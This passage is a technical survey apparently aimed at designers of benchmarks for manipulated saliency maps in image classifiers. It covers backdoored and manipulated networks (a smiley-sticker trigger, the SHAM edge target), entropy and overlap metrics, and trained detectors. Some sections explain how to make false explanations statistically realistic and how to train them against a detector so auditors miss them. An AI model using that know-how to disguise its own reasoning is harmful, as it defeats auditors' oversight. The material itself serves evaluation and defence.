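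Apicella and colleagues then compared the maps of pairs of networks on images for which both predicted the same class, which is the comparison that a benchmark needs. They measured the top-k intersection for the highest-scoring 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of the input values, using plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes. Four patterns stand out:

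- Overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights differed, either alone or together with the other two sources.
- It was generally higher when only the image order or the dropout differed.
- The gap between these conditions was clear on tables of numerical data but much smaller on images.
- On images, overlap barely depended on how closely the networks' accuracies matched, from within 0.1 points of the best network to within 3 points.

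The last pattern means that a designer cannot make honest models' maps more alike by requiring their accuracies to match more closely. The overlap values also depend on $k$, because two maps can share more cells when $k$ is larger. Even unrelated maps share 10 per cent of their top tenth on average if their high scores fall at random. A baseline from a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't apply to other settings, such as Grad-CAM on ImageNet, so a designer has to train a small pool of networks for the benchmark's own setting.

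Comparison with the control tests whether the attack changed the maps, while comparison with the pool tests whether the change exceeds the normal variation between networks. If the original and manipulated maps overlap by 0.40, and the original and control maps by 0.90, the attack clearly had an effect. But if maps from independently trained networks overlap by only 0.35 to 0.55, the difference is within the normal range, and an auditor could not use its size to identify the manipulated model.

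### What to report

- The accuracy of the original, control and manipulated models on the same images. A general claim that an attack costs no accuracy also needs the number of training runs and an equivalence margin fixed in advance.
- The agreement of the manipulated model with the original, next to the agreement of the control with the original. Dropout must be off, and the original should agree with itself on every image.
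- The average and the 99th percentile of the change in the probabilities. Logits are unsuitable for this, because a softmax shift changes them without changing the classifier. For the same reason, Srinivas and Fleuret advise using probabilities or accuracy in tests that delete pixels and record the effect on the output.
- Accuracy and agreement for each class, especially the classes that the attack targets. In a balanced test set with 1,000 classes, two classes could fall to zero and overall accuracy would drop by at most 0.2 points. ImageNet's 50 validation images per class are too few for this check, so the targeted classes need extra images.
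- Accuracy and agreement on shifted data, such as blurred or darkened images and images from another source, for the control as well as the manipulated model.
- The change in the maps on images for which the models agree, and the number of images left out. All explanation methods should get the same images.
- The same map comparison for the control and for independently trained networks.
- Whether each map explains a logit or a probability, and for which class.
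- The random seeds for starting weights, image order and dropout, each listed separately, along with the software and hardware. Apicella and colleagues warn that a single general seed may not be enough to reproduce a training run.

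## Giving manipulated maps realistic statistics

Someone who looks at the maps may notice a manipulation even if it leaves every prediction unchanged. In *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) built four altered versions of the network VGG-16 that should be progressively harder to detect this way.

The first two versions show the same Grad-CAM map for every photograph, either an evenly lit grid or a smiley face. In the third, a small network with random weights computes a different false map for each image. These maps look more plausible, but someone who goes through many of them may conclude that they are nonsense. The fourth version is a backdoor that produces the original maps unless the image contains a smiley sticker, in which case the map highlights the sticker. All four kept the original accuracy of 71.6 per cent on ImageNet. Viering and colleagues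 ranked the versions by how hard they are to detect, but did not test this ranking on viewers.

The third version needs only a small addition to the network to make false maps vary. The attacker adds a feature map to the last convolutional layer and fills it with the random network's output, multiplied by ten million. A sawtooth function connects this feature map to the logits. The function never exceeds 0.01, so it barely changes the logits. But its slope is 100, so Grad-CAM gives the new feature map a large channel weight. The attack adds the same amount to every logit, which makes it another softmax shift. However, anyone who inspects the architecture can see the extra parts.

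An obviously false map is a poor target for testing an explanation method. A careful auditor would reject the map whichever method produced it, so a method that resists producing it adds little protection. A target map unlike any that a real network produces may also be hard to achieve through training, in which case the attack fails for reasons unrelated to the explanation method.

*DiffGradCAM* similarly criticizes earlier manipulations as arbitrary, and says their creators describe them that way. But Heo and colleagues use that word only for the fixed region in location fooling. Their active fooling takes its targets from the original network's maps, which are already realistic.

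### CAM entropy

Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, measure how widely a map spreads by its Shannon entropy. They scale the map so that its cells $s_i$ sum to one and compute

$$H=-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i,$$

where a cell with a score of zero contributes nothing. If $n$ cells share the score equally, each has $1/n$ and the entropy is $\ln n$. On a 7 × 7 grid this gives:

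| Lit cells | CAM entropy |
|---|:---:|
| 1 | 0 |
| 24 (a one-cell border) | 3.18 |
| 28 | 3.33 |
| 49 (the whole grid) | 3.89 |

Real maps are uneven, but $e^H$ still gives the number of equally lit cells that would have the same entropy. A map with an entropy of 3.65 is as spread out as 38 equally lit cells.

Entropy depends on grid size. A 14 × 14 map can have an entropy of up to $\ln 196=5.28$, and enlarging each cell of a 7 × 7 map into a block of 32 × 32 pixels adds $\ln 1024=6.93$. Benchmarks should therefore compute entropy on the original coarse grid and compare only maps of the same size.

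Two laboratories could also report different entropies for the same map if they scale it differently. Suppose 28 cells have a score of 0.6 and the other 21 have 0.4. Dividing each score by the total gives an entropy of 3.87, so the map looks almost uniform. Many programs first subtract the lowest score so that the map runs from 0 to 1. This sets the 21 weaker cells to zero and lowers the entropy to 3.33.

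### How to build a SHAM

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) use CAM entropy to design a false target, the SHAM. They start from a target entropy of 3.35, about the entropy of 28 equally lit cells. They then set 28 of the 49 cells to 1, around the edge of the grid, and the cells in the centre to 0. The resulting SHAM has an entropy of 3.33. A one-cell border has only 24 cells, so four of the lit cells lie further in.

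The training recipe comes from Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2023), in *CYBORG*, who developed it to improve classifiers. People mark the regions of each training image that they consider important, and the loss penalizes the model if its CAM differs from their markings. To fool a model instead, the attacker replaces the human markings with the SHAM. With $p_y$ for the probability of the true class, $\tilde h$ for the model's map scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $m$ for the target, the loss is

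$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,(-\log p_y)+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{49}\sum_j(\tilde h_j-m_j)^2.$$

Piland, Sweet and Czajka tested this on iris scans. The task is to sort images into seven classes: real irises, artificial eyes, patterned contact lenses, printouts, synthetic images, diseased eyes, and eyes photographed after death. Systems that identify people by their irises need such a classifier to reject fakes. They trained five DenseNet-121 networks with human markings and five with the SHAM, each for 50 epochs on 1,351 images, and tested them on 81,144 images.

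| Target map in training | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|:---:|
| Human markings | 0.9723 ± 0.0021 |
| SHAM | 0.9766 ± 0.0018 |

The paper labels these figures AUROC, a different performance measure, in the table's caption, but accuracy in the column heading and the text. In the published examples, the fooled network's Grad-CAM map follows the false target around the edge of the image.

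The false target did slightly better than the human markings, and with five runs each, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. This may be because human guidance mainly helps with images unlike those in training, such as fakes from an unknown source, whereas here the training and test images came from the same seven classes.

The experiment includes no network trained without a target map, so it doesn't show how much the SHAM itself lowers accuracy. It also compares only average accuracies, not predictions on individual images.

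### Whether 3.35 is the right target

*DiffGradCAM* mistakenly labels its entropies "Shannons". A shannon, or bit, is based on base-2 logarithms, but the paper's figures use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. Anyone who took 3.35 shannons literally would light only about ten cells, whereas 28 equally lit cells have an entropy of 4.81 shannons.

The origin of the number is a bigger problem. For the figure of 3.35, the paper cites *Model Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, the journal version of the 2023 study that defines CAM entropy. That study trained DenseNet networks to tell real faces from computer-generated ones. The preprint gives these averages:

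| Source of the maps | CAM entropy | Equivalent number of cells |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Ordinary training | about 3.65 | 38 |
| Training with human guidance | 3.30 | 27 |
| Human markings | 3.0 | 20 |

A target of 3.35 therefore imitates a network that learned from human markings of faces. This is defensible for the iris experiment, where the comparison networks also had human guidance, although irises are not faces. It is harder to defend for the ImageNet networks that *DiffGradCAM* later uses to compare explanation methods, because those had ordinary training. If the face results carry over to ImageNet, a realistic target for those networks would have about 38 lit cells.

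Entropy also varies widely between training methods. Piland and colleagues tried several losses that lower it directly, and the best face detectors had entropies between 2.0 and 2.5, equivalent to spreading the saliency evenly over about 7 to 12 cells.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand deliberately altered images, also changes maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares gradient maps of ResNet50 networks on ImageNet and finds that ordinary training produces noisy maps, while adversarial training produces sparse ones. It attributes the sparsity to an implicit penalty on the sum of the absolute gradient values, since penalties of this type tend to push small values to zero. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds the same difference on smaller image collections, and shows that smoothing the feature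 maps during adversarial training makes the gradient maps more coherent.

Therefore, no single entropy value is realistic for all networks. The designer should measure entropy on the maps of honestly trained networks with the same architecture, training method, data and explanation method as the manipulated network. The control model and the pool of independently trained networks already provide such maps.

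A higher target entropy limits how far the map can shift. Two evenly lit maps that each have 28 of 49 cells lit must share at least 7 lit cells, since 28 + 28 − 49 = 7. With 38 lit cells each, they must share at least 27, or 71 per cent of each map's lit cells. An attack that imitates the diffuse maps produced by ordinary training will therefore look weaker on any measure of overlap than an attack with a compact target.

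### Measuring the maps that come out

The entropy of the target is not necessarily the entropy of the fooled model's maps. The main text of *DiffGradCAM* gives the first but not the second. The difference can be large when the attack only partly succeeds. Suppose a network's original map has 21 equally lit cells in the centre, with an entropy of 3.04, and the SHAM has the other 28 cells lit. A map halfway between them gives half of its score to each region, and its entropy is

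$$\tfrac12(3.04)+\tfrac12(3.33)+\ln 2=3.88.$$

This is almost the maximum of 3.89. The original and the target each have a plausible entropy, but the halfway map is nearly blank.

Manipulation sometimes succeeds only in part. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) trained one network each on chest X-rays, irises and faces, with a false target along the edges of the image. In their examples, the X-ray and face maps moved to the edges, but the iris network's map for a fake iris was only slightly distorted. This doesn't contradict the iris experiment in *DiffGradCAM*, because that experiment used seven classes and this network had two. It does mean that a designer cannot assume that the maps match their target.

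A designer can train for entropy directly. One of the losses in the 2023 face study penalizes the squared difference between the average entropy of the model's maps and that of the human markings, without specifying where the model should look, and the trained networks did reach the desired average. A manipulation could include a similar term that compares each false map with the original model's map of the same image:

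$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big(H(h_i(w))-H(h_i(w_0))\big)^2$$

This suggested version compares individual images because an average can hide unrealistic maps. If half the maps are blank, with an entropy of 3.89, and the other half have an entropy of 2.81, the average is still 3.35.

### What entropy misses

Entropy depends only on a map's scores, not their positions, so shuffling the cells doesn't change it. A map with 28 equally lit cells has an entropy of 3.33 whether those cells form a border, a solid block or a random scatter. A smooth, bell-shaped spot in the middle of the grid with a standard deviation of 1.33 cells has the same entropy, and is roughly the map one would expect for a photograph of a single object.

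The table compares these maps on two more statistics. "Distance" is the root-mean-square distance of the score from the centre of the grid, measured in cells. "Roughness" is the sum of the absolute differences between horizontally or vertically neighbouring cells, after the map is scaled to sum to one. The SHAM figures assume that its four extra cells are at the corners of the second ring.

| Map | Entropy | Distance | Roughness |
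|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Whole grid evenly lit | 3.89 | 2.8 | 0 |
| One-cell border | 3.18 | 3.5 | 0.83 |
| SHAM | 3.33 | 3.4 | 0.71 |
| SHAM with its cells shuffled (average) | 3.33 | 2.8 | 1.50 |
| Bell-shaped spot | 3.33 | 1.8 | 1.11 |

Shuffling about doubles the roughness. The SHAM is smoother than the bell-shaped spot because its scores change only at a single boundary. A benchmark therefore shouldn't treat smoother maps as better. It should check whether the roughness of manipulated maps falls within the range found in unmanipulated maps, since they can be too smooth as well as too rough.

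The larger problem is that the SHAM is the same for every image. If the attack fully succeeds, images of a dog on the left, a bird on the right and a car that fills the frame all produce maps with the same ring. An auditor would need only a handful of maps to notice, as Viering and colleagues argue about their own constant maps. Entropy does not reveal this repetition because it is computed for each map separately.

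### Further statistics to match

The checks below are suggestions for a designer and not an established procedure.

Honest maps vary in entropy from image to image, so a set of manipulated maps that all have an entropy of exactly 3.33 is unrealistic, even if honest maps average 3.33. Comparing whole distributions, for example at their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, is better than comparing averages.

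**Smoothness.** The roughness measure defined above is enough for coarse maps. For pixel-level maps, the designer should also compare differences between pixels that are farther apart, since two maps can match at one scale and differ at another.

The distance in the table separates the SHAM from a centred object, but the centre of mass does not, because it is in the middle of the grid for both.

**Variation across images.** With $s_i$ for the scaled map of image $i$, a convenient measure is

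$$V=H\Big(\frac1n\sum_i s_i\Big)-\frac1n\sum_i H(s_i).$$

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the average map minus the average entropy of the maps. If all maps are identical, $V$ is zero. If two maps have 24 equally lit cells each and no overlap, each map has an entropy of 3.18. Their average has 48 equally lit cells and an entropy of 3.87, so $V$ is 0.69.

The same formula can measure how the maps for different classes vary on one image. An unmanipulated network should often highlight different regions for "labrador" and "tabby cat", while a softmax shift adds the same false pattern to both maps. In *Divisive Decisions*, the wrong-class maps often highlighted the edges too, although the training had targeted only the correct-class map. Piland, Sweet and Czajka subtract the second map from the first before any scaling, which reveals more plausible features in most of their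 examples.

Viering and colleagues' random maps vary from image to image but have no meaningful relation to the images' content. If a dataset marks where the objects are, the benchmark designer can test for this by computing the share of each map's score that falls on the object, or by checking whether the map's centre of mass moves with the object. An unmanipulated network may also rely on the background, so the designer again has to compare the results with those from unmanipulated networks on the same images.

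A designer can match most of these statistics by deriving each false target from the original model's map of the same image. The simplest option is probably to mirror the map from left to right. If the original centre of mass is in column 2 of 7, the mirrored one is in column 6. Mirroring preserves the entropy, roughness, distance from the centre and both kinds of variation exactly, and removes only the map's connection with the image. Photographs with a centred object are unsuitable because mirroring barely changes their maps.

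It is unclear how well fine-tuning could teach a network to mirror its maps on new images. If it doesn't work well enough, Viering and colleagues' construction could be used instead, because the extra network that computes their false maps can be any network, including one trained to output the mirrored map. However, this construction visibly changes the architecture.

### Training a detector

Any list of statistics may omit the one that reveals the manipulation, so the designer can also train a classifier to tell manipulated maps from unmanipulated ones. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) uses Grad-CAM maps to detect images altered to mislead the model. It relies on the observation that the map of a normal image centres on the main object, while that of an altered image may centre elsewhere. The following procedure, again a suggestion, applies the idea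 to manipulated models instead.

1. Train several honest networks and several manipulated ones, with different random seeds. The honest group should include control models, so that the detector cannot simply recognise the effects of extra training.
2. Compute maps for the same images and classes from all of them, on the same grid and with the same scaling.
3. Train a small classifier on the maps from some of the networks, and test it on different networks and different images. If maps from one network appear in both training and testing, the detector may learn to recognise that network.
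4. Report the detector's accuracy on equal numbers of honest and manipulated maps, where guessing gives 50 per cent.
5. Repeat the procedure with two groups of honest networks. If the detector scores well above 50 per cent here too, something is wrong with the procedure.

The detector should run once on the maps alone and once on the maps with their images. Mirrored maps might pass the first test, but they should fail the second if the detector can learn that a map usually covers the object. The second test is closer to how a person views a coloured overlay.

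An auditor could detect manipulation more accurately with many maps from the same network than with one. If a detector classifies 60 per cent of maps correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 maps is right about 85 per cent of the time, and a vote over 101 maps about 98 per cent. But the errors on one network's maps are likely to be related, so the designer should measure the accuracy of the vote directly.

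A successful SHAM attack would almost certainly fail this check, since a detector only has to compare the edge of the map with the centre. The SHAM has realistic entropy but is unrealistic in most other ways. It can still serve as a simple, reproducible attack, as long as the benchmark does not present it as one that would deceive an attentive auditor.

The detector learns from labelled examples of the attack, which a real auditor doesn't have, so a manipulation that it catches might still deceive people. A detector's failure shows only that this detector, with this amount of training, found no difference. Viering and colleagues' backdoor would pass on all ordinary images because it leaves their maps unchanged. To test a backdoor, the designer has to include images with the trigger.

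The designer could also add the detector's output to the manipulation's loss, so that training favours false maps that the detector classifies as genuine. The final check then needs a new detector, trained from scratch on the new maps, because the manipulated network may have learned to exploit quirks of the old one.

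## Measuring how far a map has changed, and the limits of overlap scores

A benchmark needs a score for how much each map has changed. Papers use at least half a dozen such scores, and two maps can be nearly identical by one and unrelated by another. In the definitions below, $a$ is the original map, $b$ is the map after the manipulation, and $N$ is the number of cells.

### The common scores

**Top-k intersection** is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring cells that the two maps have in common. With $S$ and $T$ for the two sets of top cells, it is

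$$\frac{|S\cap T|}{k}.$$

Some papers divide instead by the number of cells that appear in either set, which gives the intersection over union (IoU). A top-k intersection of 50 per cent corresponds to an IoU of 33 per cent, so readers need to know which measure a paper reports.

**Spearman's rank correlation** compares the rank of each cell in the two maps. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of cell $i$, and there are no ties, it is

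$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

**Kendall's rank correlation** compares how two maps order each pair of cells. It subtracts the number of pairs in opposite orders from the number in the same order, then divides the result by the total number of pairs.

**Cosine similarity** and **mean squared error** use the scores themselves:

$$\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1N\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2.$$

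**Structural similarity** (SSIM) compares the two maps patch by patch and averages the results. For one patch it is

$$\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the patch, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero.

**Centre-of-mass shift** is the distance between the average positions of the score in the two maps.

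Suppose a row of four cells has the scores (8, 4, 2, 1). One manipulation swaps the two highest scores and another swaps the two lowest.

| Score | (4, 8, 2, 1) | (8, 4, 1, 2) |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Top-1 intersection | 0% | 100% |
| Top-2 intersection | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Mean squared error | 8 | 0.5 |
| Centre-of-mass shift (cells) | 0.27 | 0.07 |

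The two swaps give the same rank correlations, although only the first changes which cell is brightest. In a 49-cell map, most of the ranks belong to dim cells that viewers ignore. Top-k intersection has the opposite limitation, since changes confined to cells below the top $k$ don't affect it.

| Score | What has no effect on it |
|---|---|
| Top-k intersection | Order within the top $k$, all other cells, the size of the scores, the distance moved |
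| Spearman and Kendall | The size of the scores, the distance moved |
| Cosine similarity | Overall brightness, the distance moved |
| Mean squared error | The distance moved |
| SSIM | The distance moved, beyond the width of a patch |
| Centre-of-mass shift | Any change that leaves the average position where it was |

Cosine similarity can stay high while the top features change. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network intrusion classifiers, found that stronger perturbations lowered cosine similarity only moderately, even though the top five features and the size of the scores changed.

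Ignoring signs can also change the correlation. A map and its negative have a Spearman correlation of −1, but their absolute values have a correlation of 1. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports Spearman correlations with and without absolute values, which is sensible for any method whose scores can be negative.

### A column that moves by one cell

Suppose a 7 × 7 map has a score of 1 in each cell of its middle column and 0 elsewhere. The table compares three manipulated versions of this map. The first moves the column one cell to the right, the second moves it to the right-hand edge, and the third splits the column's score equally between the left and right edges.

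| Score | One cell right | Right edge | Both edges |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Top-7 intersection | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spearman | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.26 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Centre-of-mass shift (cells) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance (cells) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first four scores are the same whether the lit column moves to the next column or to the edge. One cell is 32 pixels wide in a photograph 224 pixels wide, so after the smaller move the lit column may still cover the same object. Of the three changes, the split has the lowest mean squared error. The centre of mass distinguishes the two moves but does not detect the split.

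The earth mover's distance gets all three right. It treats each map as a heap of earth with a total mass of one and measures the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counted as the amount moved times the distance. Xia, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments*, warn that it is often very slow to compute. This is an obstacle for maps of 50,176 pixels, but not for a grid of 49 cells.

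### Overlap that arises by chance

A designer who trains on the 28-cell SHAM might also compare the top 28 cells of each map. If the manipulated map's top 28 cells were random, each of the original's top 28 would have a 28/49 chance of being included. The overlap would then average 57 per cent, and single maps would typically vary from that by about 6 points. The overlap cannot fall below 25 per cent, because any two sets of 28 cells on this 49-cell grid share at least seven.

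The usual correction subtracts the chance level and rescales the result so that identical maps still score 1:

$$\frac{o-k/N}{1-k/N}$$

Here $o$ is the raw overlap. Two maps that share 17 of 28 cells have a corrected score of only 0.08, although their raw overlap of 61 per cent might suggest that most of the map's content was kept. The lowest possible overlap, 25 per cent, gives a corrected score of −0.75. For $k=5$ the chance level is only 10 per cent and the minimum is zero, so the correction matters much less.

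Ties can inflate the overlap further. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets many cells to exactly zero, so a map with only five positive cells has no meaningful top 28. Software that breaks ties by position fills the other 23 places with zero cells, starting from the top left corner. If one map's five positive cells are in the bottom row and another's are in the row above, the two maps share 23 of their top 28 cells, or 82 per cent, even though they have no positive cells in common. $k$ should therefore not exceed the number of positive cells.

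Papers still publish raw overlaps, which are not corrected for chance. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared maps before and after quantization, which stores a network's weights at lower precision. One of their explanation methods was LIME, which hides parts of an image at random and fits a simple model to the effect on the output. For EfficientNet-B0 with 8-bit weights, the top 20 per cent of pixels in the LIME maps had an average IoU of 0.143. Two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 0.11, so the maps agreed only slightly more than unrelated ones would. Readers could not tell this from the raw figure alone.

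The formula $k/N$ is correct only if top cells are equally likely to fall anywhere. Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so maps of two unrelated photographs will often overlap by more than $k/N$. The same problem arises in research on where people look in images. Xia and colleagues describe a score that takes its negative examples from places where people looked in other images, so that a model gains little by always predicting the centre. A benchmark can similarly compare each original map with the manipulated maps of other images and use the average overlap as the chance level.

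Han and Kim (2026) measured a similar kind of chance level in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*. Their networks use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate how much of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. They took the highest-scoring cells of each 7 × 7 map and computed the share that fell inside an expert's outline of the ventricle. This compares a map with an annotation rather than with another map, but chance inflates both kinds of overlap. Random maps scored 0.164 on this measure for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the grid.

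Han and Kim then divided the overlap by the chance level. One type of network scored 4.20 times chance on adults and 4.71 times chance on children, so its maps appear better on children. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling reverses the order. If the published ratios are simply overlap divided by chance, the raw overlaps are 0.69 for adults and 0.58 for children, and the corrected scores are 0.63 and 0.53. Dividing favours cases with a low chance level because the maximum possible ratio is higher, at 8.1 for children and 6.1 for adults. A paper should therefore state which correction it uses and report the raw overlap and chance level.

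Even after correction for chance, the size of an overlap score is hard to interpret. On adults, Han and Kim's two types of network scored 3.55 and 4.20 times chance, a difference of 18 per cent. The networks differed more when Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with filler. One network's prediction moved twice as much as when they replaced a control region, and the other's moved six times as much.

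### Scores with a moving ceiling

If two maps light $n$ cells each and have none in common, they differ by 1 in $2n$ cells. Their mean squared error is $2n/49$, the maximum for two maps with $n$ lit cells each. The table shows this maximum alongside other scores for the same maps. The SSIM figures assume that the software enlarges each cell into a block of pixels and uses patches smaller than a block.

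| Lit cells in each map | Mean squared error | SSIM | Spearman | Cosine similarity |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 5 | 0.20 | at most about 0.80 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.82 | at most about 0.18 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.98 | at most about 0.02 | −0.96 | 0 |

An error of 0.20 can mean that a five-cell map has moved entirely or that only five cells of a 20-cell map have moved. If method A produces compact maps and method B produces broad ones, A will look more robust in a table of squared errors even if an attack relocates every one of A's maps. SSIM is also biased toward compact maps, because it gives a perfect 1 wherever both maps are blank, and compact maps are blank almost everywhere.

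Scaling both maps to sum to one before computing the error only reverses the bias. Each of a map's $n$ lit cells then has a score of $1/n$, so the summed squared difference is $2/n$, or 0.4 for five cells and 0.1 for 20.

Cosine similarity has a fixed lower limit of zero for maps without negative scores. So does histogram intersection, which *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) defines as the sum of the smaller of the two scores in each cell, after scaling each map to sum to one:

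$$\sum_i\min(a_i,b_i)$$

Histogram intersection gives identical maps a score of 1 and maps with nothing in common a score of 0, however many cells they light. The score falls when a map becomes more concentrated. If a map with 20 equally lit cells shrinks to five of those cells, the score is 5 × 1/20 = 0.25, even though all five were lit before.

### Random noise that looks like an attack

In Ghorbani and colleagues' noise control, fewer than 30 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in place, which raised the question of what top-k intersection measures. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that top-k intersection exaggerates the damage because it penalises a shift of one or two pixels as much as a complete relocation.

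They propose locality-sensitive scores, abbreviated LENS. Let $N_w(S)$ be the set of all pixels within $w$ rows and $w$ columns of a pixel in $S$, which is a window of 3 × 3 pixels around each one for $w=1$ and of 7 × 7 for $w=3$. There are two scores:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|T\cap N_w(S)|}{k},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|S\cap N_w(T)|}{k}$$

Recall is the share of new top pixels that lie near an old one, and precision is the share of old top pixels that lie near a new one. With $w=1$, the column that moved by one cell scores 100 per cent on both, and the column at the edge scores zero. Kamath and colleagues also adapt the rank correlations by averaging each score with its neighbours before ranking.

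The table gives their results for Integrated Gradients on ordinarily trained networks, with $k=100$ and $w=1$ for Fashion-MNIST, and $k=1{,}000$ and $w=3$ for ImageNet.

| Images | Change | Top-k intersection | LENS recall | LENS precision |
|---|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mass-centre attack | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-k attack | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
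| ImageNet | Random noise | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | Mass-centre attack | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet | Top-k attack | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random noise does slightly more damage than a deliberate attack when measured by top-k intersection. On ImageNet, noise appears by the same measure to displace more than two thirds of the top pixels, but LENS shows that most of them moved by no more than three rows or columns. The problem is smaller for photographs of flowers and of road signs, where noise left 82 per cent of the top pixels in place.

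LENS also has a chance level, which can be high. If 1,000 pixels fall at random on a 227 × 227 image, their 7 × 7 windows cover about 62 per cent of it, so two unrelated maps with scattered top pixels would score about 0.62 on both measures. The attacked ImageNet maps score lower because real top pixels cluster, so their windows overlap and cover less of the image. The chance level is therefore higher for explanation methods that produce scattered maps, which inflates their LENS scores. On a 7 × 7 grid, $w=3$ would be useless because the window around the central cell covers the whole map.

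Kamath and colleagues also suggest choosing top pixels that are spaced apart, so that they don't cluster in one region. This makes overlap by chance more likely, because spread-out windows cover more of the image. On the flower photographs, the version with 5 × 5 windows gave a recall of 0.95 for the top-k attack and 0.97 for random noise. This version overcorrects, since it barely distinguishes a strong attack from noise.

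The attacks in these experiments didn't target LENS, so a high LENS score shows resistance to attacks with other goals. An attacker who did target LENS might lower the score further. Kamath and colleagues tried an attack that optimises a LENS score directly, but it was weaker than the original attack, even when they measured the result with LENS. They conclude that attacks on LENS may need fundamentally different ideas.

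*Quantifying True Robustness* (2025) applies a similar remedy to attacks on text explanations. It gives partial credit when an attack replaces an important word with a near-synonym, and finds that explanations then look much more stable than under the standard scores.

### Small distances and large changes in rank

Distances between scores can understate a change, whereas top-k intersection can exaggerate it. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares an original saliency map with two altered ones. The altered map that was closer to the original in Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) shared only 36 per cent of its top 50 pixels with the original, while the one farther away shared 92 per cent.

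Top-k overlap and Euclidean distance can rank two changes to a map in opposite order, even when the map has only four scores. Suppose the original map is (0.52, 0.50, 0.48, 0.46). The map (0.48, 0.46, 0.52, 0.50) is only 0.08 away in Euclidean distance, but its top two cells are both different. The map (1.04, 1.00, 0.48, 0.46) is 0.72 away and has the same top two cells as the original.

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against distances, arguing that people see only the top features. That is true of a list of the three main reasons for a credit decision. On a coloured overlay, however, scores of 0.52 and 0.48 have nearly the same colour, so a viewer would see no difference between the first altered map and the original. The two kinds of score disagree in this example, and which is right depends on how the software displays the map.

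Their ranking-based attack, ERAttack, tries to push features out of the top $k$. It lowers the sum of all gaps between a top feature $i$ and another feature $j$:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\notin S}\big(h_i(x')-h_j(x')\big)$$

If the map has no negative scores and sums to one, this equals $NT-k$, where $T$ is the total score of the original top features. Lowering it then means lowering $T$, as Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack does. The two objectives can differ on the unscaled gradients that Chen and colleagues use.

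The table compares ERAttack with an attack that maximises the squared error. It shows the percentage of top features that survived on ordinarily trained networks.

| Data | $k$ | Ranking attack | Squared-error attack |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| COMPAS (criminal records, 16 features) | 8 | 84.2 | 99.7 |
| MNIST | 50 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| ADHD (brain networks, 6,555 features) | 50 | 45.5 | 81.1 |

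The squared-error attack would badly overstate robustness on the brain networks, but on the two image collections the attacks differ by only 2 to 5 points. A benchmark should still use an attack that optimises the score it reports, or something close to it.

Chen and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't depend on a single altered image. Ranking thickness averages the gap between a top feature and another feature along the straight line from the original image to an altered one, and then averages over all such pairs and over many altered images:

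$$\Theta=\frac{1}{k(N-k)}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}_{x'}\int_0^1\big(h_i(x_t)-h_j(x_t)\big)\,dt,\qquad x_t=(1-t)x+tx'$$

If the gap between two features shrinks steadily from 0.3 to −0.1 along the line, its average is 0.1. The features swap order three quarters of the way along, but a plain count of swaps would not show how long the original order held.

On COMPAS, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of attack steps before the first top feature changed places with another, compared with 0.06 for the size of the second derivatives, which earlier defences try to reduce. This is good evidence, but it comes from one small table of data and a network trained to have large gaps. Thickness also doubles if all scores double, even though no rank changes, so it cannot compare explanation methods that use different scales. A variant avoids this by recording the share of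 the line on which the order holds.

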